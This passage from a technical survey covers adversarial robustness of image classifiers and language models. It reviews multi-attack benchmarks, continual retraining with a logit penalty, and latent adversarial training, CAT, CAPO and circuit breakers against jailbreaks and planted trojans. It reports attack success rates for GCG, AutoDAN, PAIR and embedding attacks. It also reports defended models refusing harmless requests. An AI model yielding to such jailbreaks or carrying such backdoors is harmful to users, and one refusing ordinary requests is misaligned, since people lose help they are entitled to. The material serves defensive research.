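| L2 | 1,110.0 | 904.7 |
| LPIPS | 5,823.0 | 4,947.0 |

These large values come from attacks of almost equal difficulty. Accuracy can change by at most 100 points, so a constant of 4,947 requires two difficulties within about 0.02 points of each other. A tiny error in estimating either difficulty could change the constant greatly. The constant also depends on how many attacks the developer knew about. Manifold regularisation had a low constant of 1.75, but its knowledge set contained only clean images.

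### Model size, extra data and training length

Dai and colleagues also trained their own networks to study three choices that usually improve robustness to a single known attack. They used weaker L∞ and L2 attacks to save computation, so their scores cannot be compared with those on the leaderboards.

With L∞, L2 or perceptual training, the smaller ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally had higher competitiveness ratios than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. With L∞ training, ResNet-101 had much higher clean accuracy but did worse across the attacks. Dai and colleagues suggest that larger networks overfit to the attacks they have seen. With perceptual training, however, larger networks tended to have better worst-case ratios on StAdv and ReColor.

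Adding a million synthetic images to training raised average scores for every training attack, but worst-case scores barely changed with L∞ or perceptual training, fell with L2 training and rose with training on all three Lp attacks. Under perceptual training, the extra images helped against Lp and JPEG attacks but clearly reduced the worst-case ratios for StAdv and ReColor.

Longer training also raised average performance and lowered worst-case performance. With L∞ training, worst-case performance fell mostly in the first 50 epochs. An untrained network classifies about a tenth of the images correctly by chance under any attack, but it becomes vulnerable to the worst attack as it learns to classify. With perceptual training, elastic attacks caused the decline, and adding them to the training set made little difference.

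### The leaderboard since 2023

Dai and colleagues planned to add new attacks, defences and datasets. In December 2025, the MultiRobustBench project page had a new column for computation, but it still listed the same nine attacks at 20 strengths as in 2023 and covered only CIFAR-10. The main obstacle is probably computation, since Dai and colleagues had warned that testing large networks or ImageNet models on so many attacks would take too much of it.

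### Comparing training choices on six datasets

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers fewer threat models but more datasets. It studies fine-tuning, where a developer adapts a pre-trained network to a new task with little data. On each of six datasets, it tests all 240 combinations of 40 pre-trained networks, two losses and three ways of fine-tuning. Five of the datasets contain photographs, one each of everyday objects, aircraft, flowers, pets and cars, and the sixth contains satellite images of land use.

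All training attacks were ten-step L∞ attacks with a radius of 4/255. The tests covered 23 kinds of perturbation. Twelve were the four parts of AutoAttack under each of three norms, so they represented only three threat models, one of which was the L∞ ball used in training. The other 11 perturbations were random corruptions, such as snow, blur and JPEG compression. The unseen conditions were therefore L1 attacks, L2 attacks and corruptions. The tests did not include StAdv, ReColor or optimised versions of snow and blur.

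For each dataset, the study measured accuracy on clean images, on corrupted images and under attacks in each of the three norms. The best combination was a convolutional network, ConvNeXt-Base, with supervised pre-training on a large version of ImageNet and fine-tuning with TRADES. Its accuracies across the six datasets and five conditions totalled 19.79 out of 30, an average of about 66 per cent. On the everyday-object and satellite datasets, the best combinations exceeded 80 per cent in every condition.

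Convolutional networks ranked first on all six datasets, even though attention-based networks have become more popular. Among small networks, hybrids of the two designs did best. Large networks clearly beat smaller ones, unlike in MultiRobustBench. Pre-training may explain the difference, because Dai and colleagues trained from random weights, but neither experiment tested this.

TRADES beat ordinary adversarial training overall, and its advantage grew with network size, but the two losses did about equally well on attention-based networks. In the study's version of TRADES, the attacker maximises cross-entropy against the label instead of divergence from the clean output. This allowed both losses to use the same attack method, but it means the original TRADES attack described earlier was not tested directly.

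The best kind of pre-training depended on the amount of fine-tuning. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, supervised pre-training on ordinary images gave the best results, and no network with adversarial pre-training ranked higher than ninth. Networks with adversarial pre-training took the top three places when fine-tuning lasted only five epochs or changed only the final layer. The best result from full 50-epoch fine-tuning was 61 per cent higher than the best five-epoch result.

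*A Guide to Robust Generalization* also recommends considering a different loss for fine-tuning than for adversarial pre-training. On five of the six datasets, the best adversarially pre-trained network had switched losses. But all these networks were pre-trained with ordinary adversarial training, so switching always meant changing to TRADES. The result may only reflect the general advantage of TRADES.

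The study also measured whether combinations that did well in one condition did well in the others. The average rank correlation was 0.80, with the highest, 0.87, for hybrid networks. This suggests that a good combination often helps in several conditions. However, some of the correlation probably comes from differences in general accuracy, since a better pre-trained network can raise all five accuracies without reducing how much accuracy the model loses under attack.

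The developers fine-tuned a separate network for every dataset, so the results show which training choices work across datasets, but not whether a network made robust on one dataset would stay robust on another.

### Cleaning the input instead of retraining the model

Purification leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to remove the attack from each input before the classifier labels it. The noise-removing network that won the 2017 contest was an early example. Later purifiers often use a generative model to add random noise and then remove it, or to search for a clean image close to the input. Purification does not need a separate classifier for each attack, but its success may still depend on how the attack changes the image. A purifier built to remove added noise may fail against StAdv, which may not leave any. RobustBench and MultiRobustBench exclude models that use randomness or an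 optimisation loop to classify an image, which rules out many purifiers. Croce and colleagues explain that such defences often only make gradient-based attacks harder, and that testing them reliably requires an adaptive attack for each one. A purifier's accuracy under AutoAttack alone is therefore weak evidence that it is more robust than a model trained with TRADES or variation regularisation.

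## Regularised retraining as new attacks appear

No model in MultiRobustBench did well against all nine attack types, and researchers keep publishing new attacks. Dai and colleagues (2025) start from the premise that developers cannot anticipate every attack and should plan to update a deployed model when a new attack appears. They propose short rounds of extra training with a penalty on changes in the logits. The penalty is meant to give the model some protection against a new attack before anyone discovers it, and to stop each update from undoing earlier protection.

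### Continual adaptive robustness

The goal is called continual adaptive robustness. At any time, the developer knows a certain set of attacks, and the model's loss is measured with the attacker choosing the worst of them for each image. If the loss is the error rate, it equals one minus union accuracy. The definition sets two limits on this loss and a grace period:

- δ_known is the highest acceptable loss when no attack is new.
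- δ_unknown is a higher limit that applies while an attack is new.
- Δt, the grace period, is how long an attack counts as new after the developer discovers it.

Suppose a company trains an image classifier against L2 attacks and deploys it. It sets δ_known at 45 per cent error, δ_unknown at 70 per cent and the grace period at one day. At first, the model's error rate under L2 attacks must not exceed 45 per cent. At 9 a.m. on 10 June, researchers publish StAdv. The limit rises to 70 per cent, but it now covers L2 attacks and StAdv together. By 9 a.m. on 11 June, the company must reduce the error rate under both to at most 45 per cent.

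The 70 per cent limit applies as soon as the company learns of StAdv, before it can change the model, so the model deployed in March must already have some robustness to an unseen attack. The grace period starts when the developer discovers the attack, not when an attacker first uses it. An attacker who keeps a method secret for months can therefore do damage that the definition does not count, and Dai and colleagues accept that developers would need a monitoring system to detect such attacks. If new attacks arrive more often than once per grace period, the stricter limit never applies.

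Two simpler strategies each meet only part of the goal. Retraining from scratch on every known attack takes a long time, so it needs a long grace period. Training once for robustness to unseen attacks, as in perceptual adversarial training, needs no updates but leaves the error rate high on many attacks.

### Fine-tuning with a logit penalty

Dai and colleagues call their procedure continual robust training. The developer first runs 100 epochs of adversarial training on the attacks known at the start. Each time a new attack appears, the developer fine-tunes the model for 10 epochs. They compared three ways to choose the fine-tuning attacks:

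1. Use only the newest attack.
2. Run every known attack on each image and train on the worst result, which is the MAX objective.
3. Sample one known attack for each batch, with a probability proportional to its recent average loss. Croce and Hein devised this strategy for Lp attacks.

With sampling, three attacks with recent losses of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 are chosen for 20, 33 and 47 per cent of batches. Each batch uses only one attack, so an update takes about the same time however many attacks the developer knows.

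The penalty, adversarial L2 regularisation, is the average over training images of

λ · max ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂, over all x′ in C(x)

Here h gives the logits and C(x) is the set of images that the chosen attack can produce. If an attack can move the logits from (2.0, 1.0) to (1.4, 1.8) and no further, the distance is 1.0, and λ = 0.5 adds 0.5 to the loss. TRADES has a similar term based on KL divergence, and adversarial logit pairing penalises the squared distance between logits for an image chosen to raise the classification loss.

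To save time, Dai and colleagues search for the largest distance with a single gradient step. For attacks such as StAdv, they use the attack's own search method but maximise logit distance instead of classification loss.

### A bound for any two attacks

The penalty comes from a bound on the difference between a model's losses under two attacks. Suppose the loss changes by at most M₁ per unit of change in the logits and always lies between 0 and M₂. Let L₁ and L₂ be the expected losses under attacks with allowed sets C₁ and C₂, where L₁ is the larger. Theorem 3.1 states that, for n independently drawn images and with probability at least 1 − ρ,

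L₁ − L₂ ≤ M₁ · average of [ d₁(x) + d₂(x) ] + M₂ · √( ln(2/ρ) / 2n )

where d₁(x) and d₂(x) are the largest distances that the two attacks can move the logits from their clean values.

The proof takes the most damaging image that each attack can produce from x. The difference between these two images' losses is at most M₁ times the distance between their logits. By the triangle inequality through the clean logits, that distance is at most d₁ + d₂. The last term allows for using a sample of images instead of the whole distribution. It should be twice as large, because the difference between two losses can range from −M₂ to M₂, but it is small with thousands of images.

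The 2022 bound behind variation regularisation required the target set to contain the source set. Theorem 3.1 has no such condition, so it applies to pairs such as an L2 ball and StAdv, where neither contains the other.

### What the bound leaves open

Like the 2022 bound, the theorem limits the gap between two losses but not the losses themselves, so even a useless network that gives every image the same output satisfies it. A corollary limits the gap between the clean loss and the loss under the worse of the two attacks for each image. This usefully limits the attacked loss only if the clean loss is low, so training still needs the classification term.

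Dai and colleagues tracked the clean loss and the loss under attack while fine-tuning an L2-trained network on StAdv. The gap between them grew with or without a penalty. Without a penalty, the clean loss fell while the loss under attack rose. With one, both fell, but the clean loss fell faster. The penalty therefore did more in this test than make the two losses similar.

A second difficulty is that the bound contains distances for both attacks, but initial training can penalise only the distance for the attack the developer knows. A network could barely respond to small L2 changes and still react sharply when pixels move. The theorem does not show that lowering d₁ lowers d₂, so the method depends on a link between the attacks, much like the expansion function in the 2022 theory. The strength of that link seems to vary between datasets. Adding the penalty to L2 training raised StAdv accuracy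 from 2.1 to 48.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 10.7 to 28.2 per cent on ImageNette, but only from 4.2 to 6.2 per cent on CIFAR-100.

The theorem also does not apply directly to accuracy, because it requires a bounded, continuous loss and the error rate jumps when a prediction changes. Cross-entropy is continuous but has no upper bound, so it does not meet the requirement either.

### Four attacks in sequence

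In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, a WideResNet-28-10 was trained first on L2 attacks, then on StAdv, L∞ and ReColor in turn. The table gives accuracy in per cent when each update used only the newest attack. The last column is union accuracy over the attacks known at that stage.

| Newest attack | Penalty | Clean | L2 | StAdv | L∞ | ReColor | Union, known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 (initial training) | No | 91.2 | 69.7 | 2.1 | 28.4 | 44.9 | 69.7 |
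| L2 (initial training) | Yes | 89.4 | 69.8 | 48.2 | 34.0 | 65.5 | 69.8 |
| StAdv | No | 80.9 | 45.5 | 54.5 | 6.1 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| StAdv | Yes | 87.2 | 62.2 | 61.5 | 21.4 | 70.9 | 55.0 |
| L∞ | No | 88.0 | 70.5 | 11.2 | 41.6 | 63.5 | 8.0 |
| L∞ | Yes | 88.7 | 69.2 | 47.3 | 42.1 | 68.6 | 36.7 |
| ReColor | No | 90.4 | 66.5 | 3.9 | 29.6 | 69.0 | 2.5 |
| ReColor | Yes | 90.5 | 61.6 | 25.8 | 27.4 | 69.3 | 19.2 |

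Without the penalty, fine-tuning on StAdv lowered L2 accuracy by 24 points, and fine-tuning on L∞ attacks then removed most of the StAdv robustness. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on something new loses what it learned earlier. The penalty reduced these losses to about 8 and 14 points. Even with the penalty, StAdv accuracy had fallen from 61.5 to 25.8 per cent by the end.

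Replaying earlier attacks helped more. With the sampling strategy, the final StAdv accuracy was 44.8 per cent without the penalty and 58.5 per cent with it. Replay is easy in this setting because the developer still has the code for every earlier attack.

The main reported gain is 5.48 percentage points of union accuracy, from 29.44 to 34.92 per cent, for the sampling strategy at the end of the sequence. The paper's introduction describes this as a gain on L2, StAdv and ReColor, but the figures match union accuracy over all four attacks.

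Going by the CIFAR-10 results, the company in the earlier example would meet its limits if it used the penalty. On 10 June, when the limit is 70 per cent, the network with the penalty has an error rate of at most 68.7 per cent, compared with at least 97.9 per cent for the network without it. After 3.5 hours of fine-tuning with sampling and the penalty, the error rate under both attacks is 44.2 per cent, just within the final limit. Sampling without the penalty gives 51.9 per cent.

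These figures may be too high. The main experiments used the full AutoAttack for Lp attacks but 20-step gradient searches for StAdv and ReColor, which can overestimate robustness if the penalty masks gradients. The StAdv results also vary between tests. Two sets of results include an L∞-trained network with the penalty, and it is probably the same network because its clean accuracy is 83.18 per cent in both and its L∞ accuracy is almost identical. Its StAdv accuracy is 34.8 per cent in one set and 19.5 per cent in the other.

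### Other datasets and starting attacks

Dai and colleagues repeated the experiment on ImageNette and CIFAR-100, and with a second sequence of attacks (L∞, StAdv, ReColor, then L2). They fine-tuned for 10 epochs per attack. The table gives final union accuracy over the four attacks, in per cent.

| Dataset and first attack | Sampling | Sampling with penalty | MAX fine-tuning | MAX from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
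| CIFAR-10, L2 | 29.4 | 34.9 | 36.0 | 37.4 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 37.2 | 38.2 | 41.5 | 37.4 |
| ImageNette, L2 | 36.3 | 42.6 | 41.4 | 55.3 |
| ImageNette, L∞ | 50.6 | 52.0 | 54.2 | 55.3 |
| CIFAR-100, L2 | 10.6 | 8.1 | 14.6 | 18.7 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | 15.8 | 16.0 | 18.6 | 19.2 |

The penalty helped substantially in two of the six cases, both of which started with L2 attacks. It made little difference in the three that started with L∞ attacks. On CIFAR-100 with an L2 start, it raised union accuracy after the first two updates but lowered it after the last. Dai and colleagues think that resisting several attacks at once is hard on CIFAR-100.

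The choice of first attack often mattered more than the penalty. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, starting with L∞ attacks without the penalty gave higher final union accuracy than starting with L2 attacks with the penalty. A developer who already knows several attacks might therefore gain more from choosing which to train on first than from adding the penalty, although two sequences are too few to establish a general rule.

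MAX fine-tuning without the penalty beat sampling with the penalty in five of the six cases, but it was slower. On CIFAR-10 with an L2 start, the last update took 8.5 hours with MAX and 3.4 hours with sampling and the penalty. When sampling with the penalty ran for 25 epochs per attack, its last update took 7.8 hours and union accuracy reached 36.8 per cent, slightly above MAX. With an L∞ start, the longer training reached 40.0 per cent, still below MAX. These experiments did not combine MAX fine-tuning with the penalty.

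### Clean accuracy and training time

The penalty's effect on clean accuracy also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10 with an L2 start, the penalty lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points in initial training but raised it by a point in the final network. On CIFAR-100 with an L∞ start, it lowered final clean accuracy from 62.4 to 57.6 per cent. Dai and colleagues also tried penalising the features before the last layer instead of the logits. On CIFAR-10 this gave similar robustness but lower clean accuracy.

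They describe the extra training time as small. The penalty added about an hour (43 per cent) to a final update that took 2.3 hours without it. In the main results, it nearly doubled initial training time, from 8.7 to 17.2 hours, although another set of results gives 11.2 hours with the penalty.

The whole CIFAR-10 sequence took 26.9 hours, compared with 61.1 hours for MAX training from scratch. But training from scratch on one randomly chosen attack per batch took 13.2 hours and reached 30.8 per cent union accuracy, four points below the regularised sequence. The main advantage of fine-tuning is a faster response to each new attack; the last update took only 3.4 hours.

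### Random noise as a cheaper penalty

The search for the largest logit distance accounts for most of the extra computation. Dai and colleagues therefore also tested the penalty described earlier that replaces the search with uniform or Gaussian random noise.

In initial training, noise worked about as well as the search. The 12 test attacks were L2, L∞, StAdv, ReColor and eight attacks from the revised ImageNet-UA. After L2 training on CIFAR-10, union accuracy over all 12 rose from 0.1 per cent to 5.9 with the logit penalty, 4.2 with Gaussian noise and 6.2 with uniform noise. After L∞ training, it reached 5.5 per cent with the logit penalty, 6.3 with Gaussian noise and 8.4 with uniform noise. Both kinds of noise lowered accuracy on the attack used in training, but the logit penalty did not. Increasing the noise, much like increasing the penalty weight, raised union accuracy but lowered accuracy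 on clean images and on the training attack.

Dai and colleagues trained ImageNette networks on each of the 12 attack types without a penalty, then fine-tuned each network on every type, giving 144 pairs. When the two types were the same, the new attack was a stronger version of the first. The logit penalty raised union accuracy over the two attacks in most pairs, including by 7.85 points when a network moved from L2 attacks to Snow. The paper describes this as its largest fine-tuning gain, but also reports a gain of 8.66 points from StAdv to Kaleidoscope, one of the ImageNet-UA attacks. Uniform noise lowered union accuracy in many pairs. Dai and colleagues suggest that noise penalties sacrifice accuracy on the attacks used in training, which during fine-tuning are the ones the network most needs to resist.

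In fine-tuning, the logit penalty lowered clean accuracy, and it generally lowered accuracy on the first attack when the new attack was L∞. Variation regularisation also helped in some pairs, but much less consistently.

A developer could therefore use noise in initial training, where it saves the most time, and switch to the logit penalty for updates. This approach calls for some caution, because networks initially trained with the logit penalty improved more consistently after fine-tuning than those initially trained with noise.

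### The Snow attack

Dai and colleagues report one exception to the gains on unseen attacks. For many initial attacks, regularisation lowered accuracy under Snow.

On CIFAR-10, this problem mainly affected the noise penalties. At the highest strength tested for each network, uniform noise lowered Snow accuracy for 10 of the 12 initial attacks. For a network trained on elastic attacks, Snow accuracy fell from 53.7 to 28.9 per cent and clean accuracy from 94.1 to 67.8 per cent, so the network had become worse at classifying images in general. The logit penalty at its highest strength raised Snow accuracy for 10 of the 12 initial attacks. Snow accuracy fell by two points for elastic attacks and from 92.0 to 83.8 per cent for Snow itself.

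In the same tests, the results depended heavily on the first attack. Networks trained first against Snow, Pixel, Wood, Glitch or Kaleidoscope, all from ImageNet-UA, had zero union accuracy over the 12 attacks, with or without the logit penalty.

### Other ways to limit forgetting

Dai and colleagues point out that an earlier method for adapting to a series of attacks covered only new ways of searching the same L∞ ball. In their own experiments they add new threat models, which is a harder test, but they assume that the developer has working code for each new attack. A company that discovers an attack through an incident may have only a few altered images.

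*Robustness Under Data Scarcity* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method for cases where only a few adversarial examples are available at each stage. The method includes a margin loss and aims to limit forgetting.

Another approach is to keep separate components for different attacks. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) trains specialised experts and selects routers to combine their knowledge, so that training on a new attack need not overwrite earlier defences. It also describes an older replay method that stores past samples in a buffer and preserves clean accuracy through distillation, in which one model learns to match another's outputs. *COPA* (2026) uses replay in language models to limit forgetting while adapting to new kinds of malicious instructions hidden in a model's input.

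## Latent adversarial training of language models

The defences described so far protect image classifiers. An attacker of a language model usually wants text that the developer trained the model to withhold, and a prompt that produces such text is called a jailbreak. Developers update their models as people find new jailbreaks, but each updated model still faces attacks that were unknown when it was trained. Latent adversarial training (LAT) tries to prepare a model for these attacks by perturbing its internal activations, rather than its input, during training.

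### Why the image recipe does not carry over

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. PGD needs to change its input in small steps, as it can with pixel values, but no token is only slightly different from "cat". An attacker who can add 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10⁹⁰ possible combinations. R2D2, an early defence for language models, still searches among these combinations during training. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that each update of an R2D2 training attack takes 2,570 passes through the model, and that one training batch took 1,568 seconds.

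Text also has no accepted measure of distance. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request. But a request can keep its meaning even when it is completely rewritten, so a limit on the number of changed tokens would leave out many real attacks.

Failure is also harder to define for a language model than for a classifier, which fails when it gives the wrong label. Harmful text can take many forms, so a person or another model has to judge each answer. Testers also have to check that the model still gives useful answers and does not refuse harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would resist every jailbreak.

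### Perturbing hidden activations

LAT splits the model into two parts. The first, f, turns an input x into the activations of a hidden layer, and the second, g, turns those activations into an output. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) trained models to solve

minimise over θ: E [ max L( g(f(x) + δ), y ), over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε ]

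Latent adversarial training uses the min-max objective of adversarial training but applies the perturbation δ to the hidden layer instead of the input. Activations are continuous, so PGD works on them even when the input is text.

Suppose a layer has two activations, (0.5, 0.2), and the rest of the model computes a score by doubling the first and subtracting the second, which gives 0.8. An attacker who can move the activations by an L2 distance of up to 0.1 can lower the score by at most 0.1 × √5, to about 0.58. If the model still gives the right answer at 0.58, it resists any altered input that moves the activations by no more than 0.1, however the attacker made it. An input that moves them further may still succeed. For text this reasoning is only a loose guide, because a jailbreak that adds words also adds activations that have no counterpart in the original.

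The ball can also contain activations that no real input produces. Casper and colleagues reduce this risk by clipping each perturbed activation to the range found in the current batch. They use the perturbations only as a stand-in for inputs that the developer has not thought of, and do not expect a real attacker to have access to the hidden layers.

Developers have to choose the layer and radius by trial and error. Casper and colleagues got the best results from fairly early layers in language models, such as layer 4 of 32, and from the last activations before pooling in an image network. They found no principled way to set the radius, and scaling it to each neuron's usual range made no clear difference.

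### Held-out attacks and trojans

Casper and colleagues tested LAT on new attacks and on trojans, two kinds of failure that they left out of training. Trojans are hidden faults that make a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. The researchers planted eight trojans in each model with poisoned data, then fine-tuned the model on clean data with LAT, ordinary adversarial training or random disturbances of the hidden layer.

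The image task used a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and 18 attacks from the revised ImageNet-UA, none limited by an Lp norm. For each method, Casper and colleagues trained networks with several radii and plotted clean accuracy against accuracy under attack. LAT gave the best trade-offs throughout. It increased the area under the curve of best trade-offs by 68 per cent more than adversarial training did, both for the new attacks and for trojans triggered by a small patch, but by only 1.5 per cent more for trojans triggered by natural features of a photograph. Most networks became less robust to the new attacks after Lp adversarial training.

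The gains on text were much smaller. In the second task, a DeBERTa classifier had to recognise descriptions of people being injured, and the unseen attacks were examples that people had written to fool such classifiers. LAT outperformed adversarial training on token embeddings by 1.1 per cent for these attacks and 1.0 per cent for trojans.

The third task used the chat model Llama-2-7B and two datasets of good and bad answers. Casper and colleagues planted the same trojans for both datasets, but LAT removed them better than adversarial training with one dataset and worse with the other. With some settings, all three methods made a trojan more entrenched, even though the training data contained no triggers. The researchers did not test jailbreaks.

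### Targeted perturbations and jailbreaks

In the objective above, the attacker only tries to make the right answer less likely. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attacker a specific harmful answer ỹ to aim for:

δ* = the δ within the limits that minimises L( g(f(x) + δ), ỹ )

The defender then trains the model to give a safe answer y despite that disturbance, with a regulariser that preserves normal behaviour:

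minimise over θ: E [ L( g(f(x) + δ*), y ) ] + λ · E [ KL divergence from the original model, on harmless prompts ]

Sheshadri and colleagues also tried replacing the KL term with ordinary training on harmless conversations, but the KL term generally worked better. They perturbed four layers at once, spaced through the network, with a separate L2 limit on the perturbation at each layer.

The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B in per cent. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the last column gives the average success rate of five kinds of jailbreak. Refusal training rewards refusals of harmful requests and penalises harmful answers. In the last row, the developers combined this training with attacks on both token embeddings and hidden layers.

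| Training | MMLU | Harmless requests answered | Jailbreak success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.8 | 100.0 | 21.8 |
| Refusal training | 63.9 | 100.0 | 7.2 |
| Refusal training with embedding and latent attacks | 61.3 | 99.8 | 2.2 |

None of the jailbreaks appeared in training, so some robustness to disturbed activations carried over to text attacks. Refusal training alone raised the success rate of one of the five attacks from 8.9 to 14.3 per cent, and the combined method lowered it to 3.3 per cent. The table does not separate the effects of the latent and embedding attacks. On Llama-2-7B, the combined method answered 96.2 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 94.4 per cent without the latent attacks and 97.6 per cent for the original model.

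The experiment on trojans produced a larger difference. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that another group had trained to behave harmfully after a secret trigger, and fine-tuned them without using the trigger. A separate model scored how harmless the answers were. For one of the five, the score with the trigger present was −12.9 before fine-tuning, −8.7 after fine-tuning to prefer harmless answers, and 2.7 when the fine-tuning included targeted LAT. The developers knew roughly what kind of behaviour to remove, which Casper and colleagues had not assumed.

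Targeted LAT was less successful at erasing knowledge permanently. After models had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity material, Sheshadri and colleagues retrained them repeatedly on two examples of that material. Retraining recovered, on average, 60 per cent of the lost test performance in models that had unlearned with LAT and 75 per cent in those that had unlearned without it.

Sheshadri and colleagues found latent adversarial training hard to tune and did not test models with more than 10 billion parameters. They also found ways to jailbreak their Llama-3 model by hand.

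### Training on perturbed token embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues perturb the model earlier, at the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that a language model first converts tokens into. Their attacker can move every embedding in the prompt by a limited L2 distance. They set this limit as a fraction of the average size of the model's embeddings, 0.05 for Mistral-7B. Constructing an attack takes only ten gradient steps, so a training batch takes 3.2 seconds, compared with 1,568 for R2D2.

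Their first method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), minimises the average of

−0.5 · log p(y | x + δ) + 0.5 · log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(y′ | x′)

Here x is a harmful request, y a refusal, ŷ a harmful answer and δ the disturbance that makes ŷ most likely, while x′ is an ordinary request and y′ a good answer to it. The first term moves the model towards refusing, the second moves it away from the harmful answer, and the third keeps it useful. If the probabilities of y, ŷ and y′ are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, the loss is 0.35 − 1.15 + 0.22 = −0.58. A model that starts refusing ordinary requests might lower the probability of y′ to 0.01, which raises the third term from 0.22 to 4.61. The second term could fall without limit as the harmful answer becomes less likely, and models that kept lowering it stopped answering harmless requests, so Xhonneux and colleagues cut it off at a set value.

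Their second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the new model's probabilities p under attack with the original model's probabilities p₀ without one:

h = log [ p(y | x + δ) / p₀(y | x) ] − log [ p(ŷ | x + δ) / p₀(ŷ | x) ]

loss = ( h − 1/(2β) )²

With β at 0.25, the target for h is 2. If training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the harmful answer, h is 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.39 and the loss is 0.38. The loss rises again if h exceeds 2, which keeps the model close to the original.

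The table shows some of the results. MT-Bench scores the quality of answers out of 10, and the other columns are percentages. GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR are automated attacks that produce text, and R2D2 is a method that trains models on GCG attacks. The results label the second Zephyr model CAPO, but the discussion and training settings describe CAT.

| Model and training | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered | GCG success | AutoDAN success | PAIR success |
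|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, original | 8.14 | 97.5 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 40.0 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 7.39 | 65.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 40.0 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 7.53 | 90.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 6.74 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 65.0 | 90.0 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 5.81 | 100.0 | 17.5 | 0.0 | 77.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 7.28 | 100.0 | 75.0 | 60.0 | 87.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 5.51 | 99.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
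| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 5.74 | 42.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 60.0 |

R2D2 stopped the attack used in its training, but the PAIR attack still succeeded 60 per cent of the time. The model also refused more than half of the harmless requests, including "Tell me a story". These requests shared the grammar of its harmful training examples, so it had partly learned to refuse requests based on their grammar.

Although CAT and CAPO don't use text attacks in training, GCG's success rate fell sharply on all three models. CAPO depended on its embedding attacks. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained a small Gemma model with the CAPO loss, GCG's success rate fell by 52.5 percentage points with the attacks and by 2.5 points without them. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. This correlation may not hold for other models, because all those tested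 were versions of Gemma and the p-value of 0.0075 suggests there were only four.

PAIR was harder to stop. CAT did not change its success rate on Phi-3-mini and reduced it only from 90 to 77.5 per cent on Mistral-7B. Xhonneux and colleagues describe the Phi-3-mini model trained with CAPO as 100 per cent robust, but their results include a fourth attack that succeeded on 17.5 per cent of requests. The attack tests used only 40 harmful requests, so each one accounts for 2.5 percentage points of a result.

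CAT lowered the answer quality of every model in the table. Its effect on refusals depended on the test. The CAT-trained Zephyr model answered almost all the harmless requests but refused 217 of 5,700 MMLU questions asked in the usual chat format. R2D2 refused 308, and the original model refused none. MMLU tests normally leave out the chat format, which would hide these refusals.

### Circuit breakers

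Representation rerouting, better known as circuit breakers, uses no attacker in training. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, reasoned that many different prompts can lead to the same harmful answer, so it should be enough to change the activations that produce the answer. Their loss at step t of T is

c₁ · max( 0, cos( r₀(x), r(x) ) ) + c₂ · ‖ r₀(x′) − r(x′) ‖₂

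with c₁ = α(1 − t/2T) and c₂ = α · t/2T

r₀ and r are the hidden activations of the original and the new model, x is a harmful text and x′ an ordinary one. The first term is the cosine of the angle between the old and new activations. It reaches zero when the two are at right angles, and the maximum stops training from pushing them further apart. The second term keeps activations for ordinary text where they were. Its weight grows from zero until the two terms count equally at the end.

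The table gives attack success rates in per cent. The embedding attack can change token embeddings without limit. The last column averages ten tests, including one with no attack.

| Model and training | MT-Bench | GCG | PAIR | Embedding attack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 7.60 | 88.7 | 69.5 | 92.1 | 76.7 |
| Mistral-7B, R2D2 | 6.00 | 7.8 | 59.9 | 46.3 | 31.7 |
| Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | 7.53 | 11.2 | 23.3 | 15.7 | 9.8 |
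| Llama-3-8B, original | 8.05 | 44.5 | 18.7 | 80.4 | 38.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers | 8.00 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 9.6 | 3.8 |

Circuit breakers had a much lower average attack success rate than R2D2, with almost no loss of answer quality. They affected refusals more than answer quality. On WildChat, a set of real user requests, the refusal rate rose from 2.0 to 3.4 per cent for Mistral and from 2.2 to 6.2 per cent for Llama-3.

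Zou and colleagues call the attacks unseen because the models did not train on them. But they chose the training settings using ready-made attacks from the HarmBench benchmark, which also supplied many of the test attacks, so the tests were not fully independent of the design. When they trained on one category of harm at a time, protection in the other categories depended largely on their similarity to the training category. The experiments covered single exchanges, not long conversations.

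### Stronger attacks and human red-teamers

A month later, Schwinn (2024) overturned the result for embedding attacks in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reaching a 100 per cent success rate with a few simple changes to the attack. This shows that the first test was too weak, but not that text attacks would succeed as often, because embedding attacks require the model's weights and cannot be run through an ordinary chat window. Xhonneux and colleagues had found that unlimited embedding attacks broke all of their models too. They took this as a sign that the models were not masking gradients, and claimed robustness only within a limited radius.

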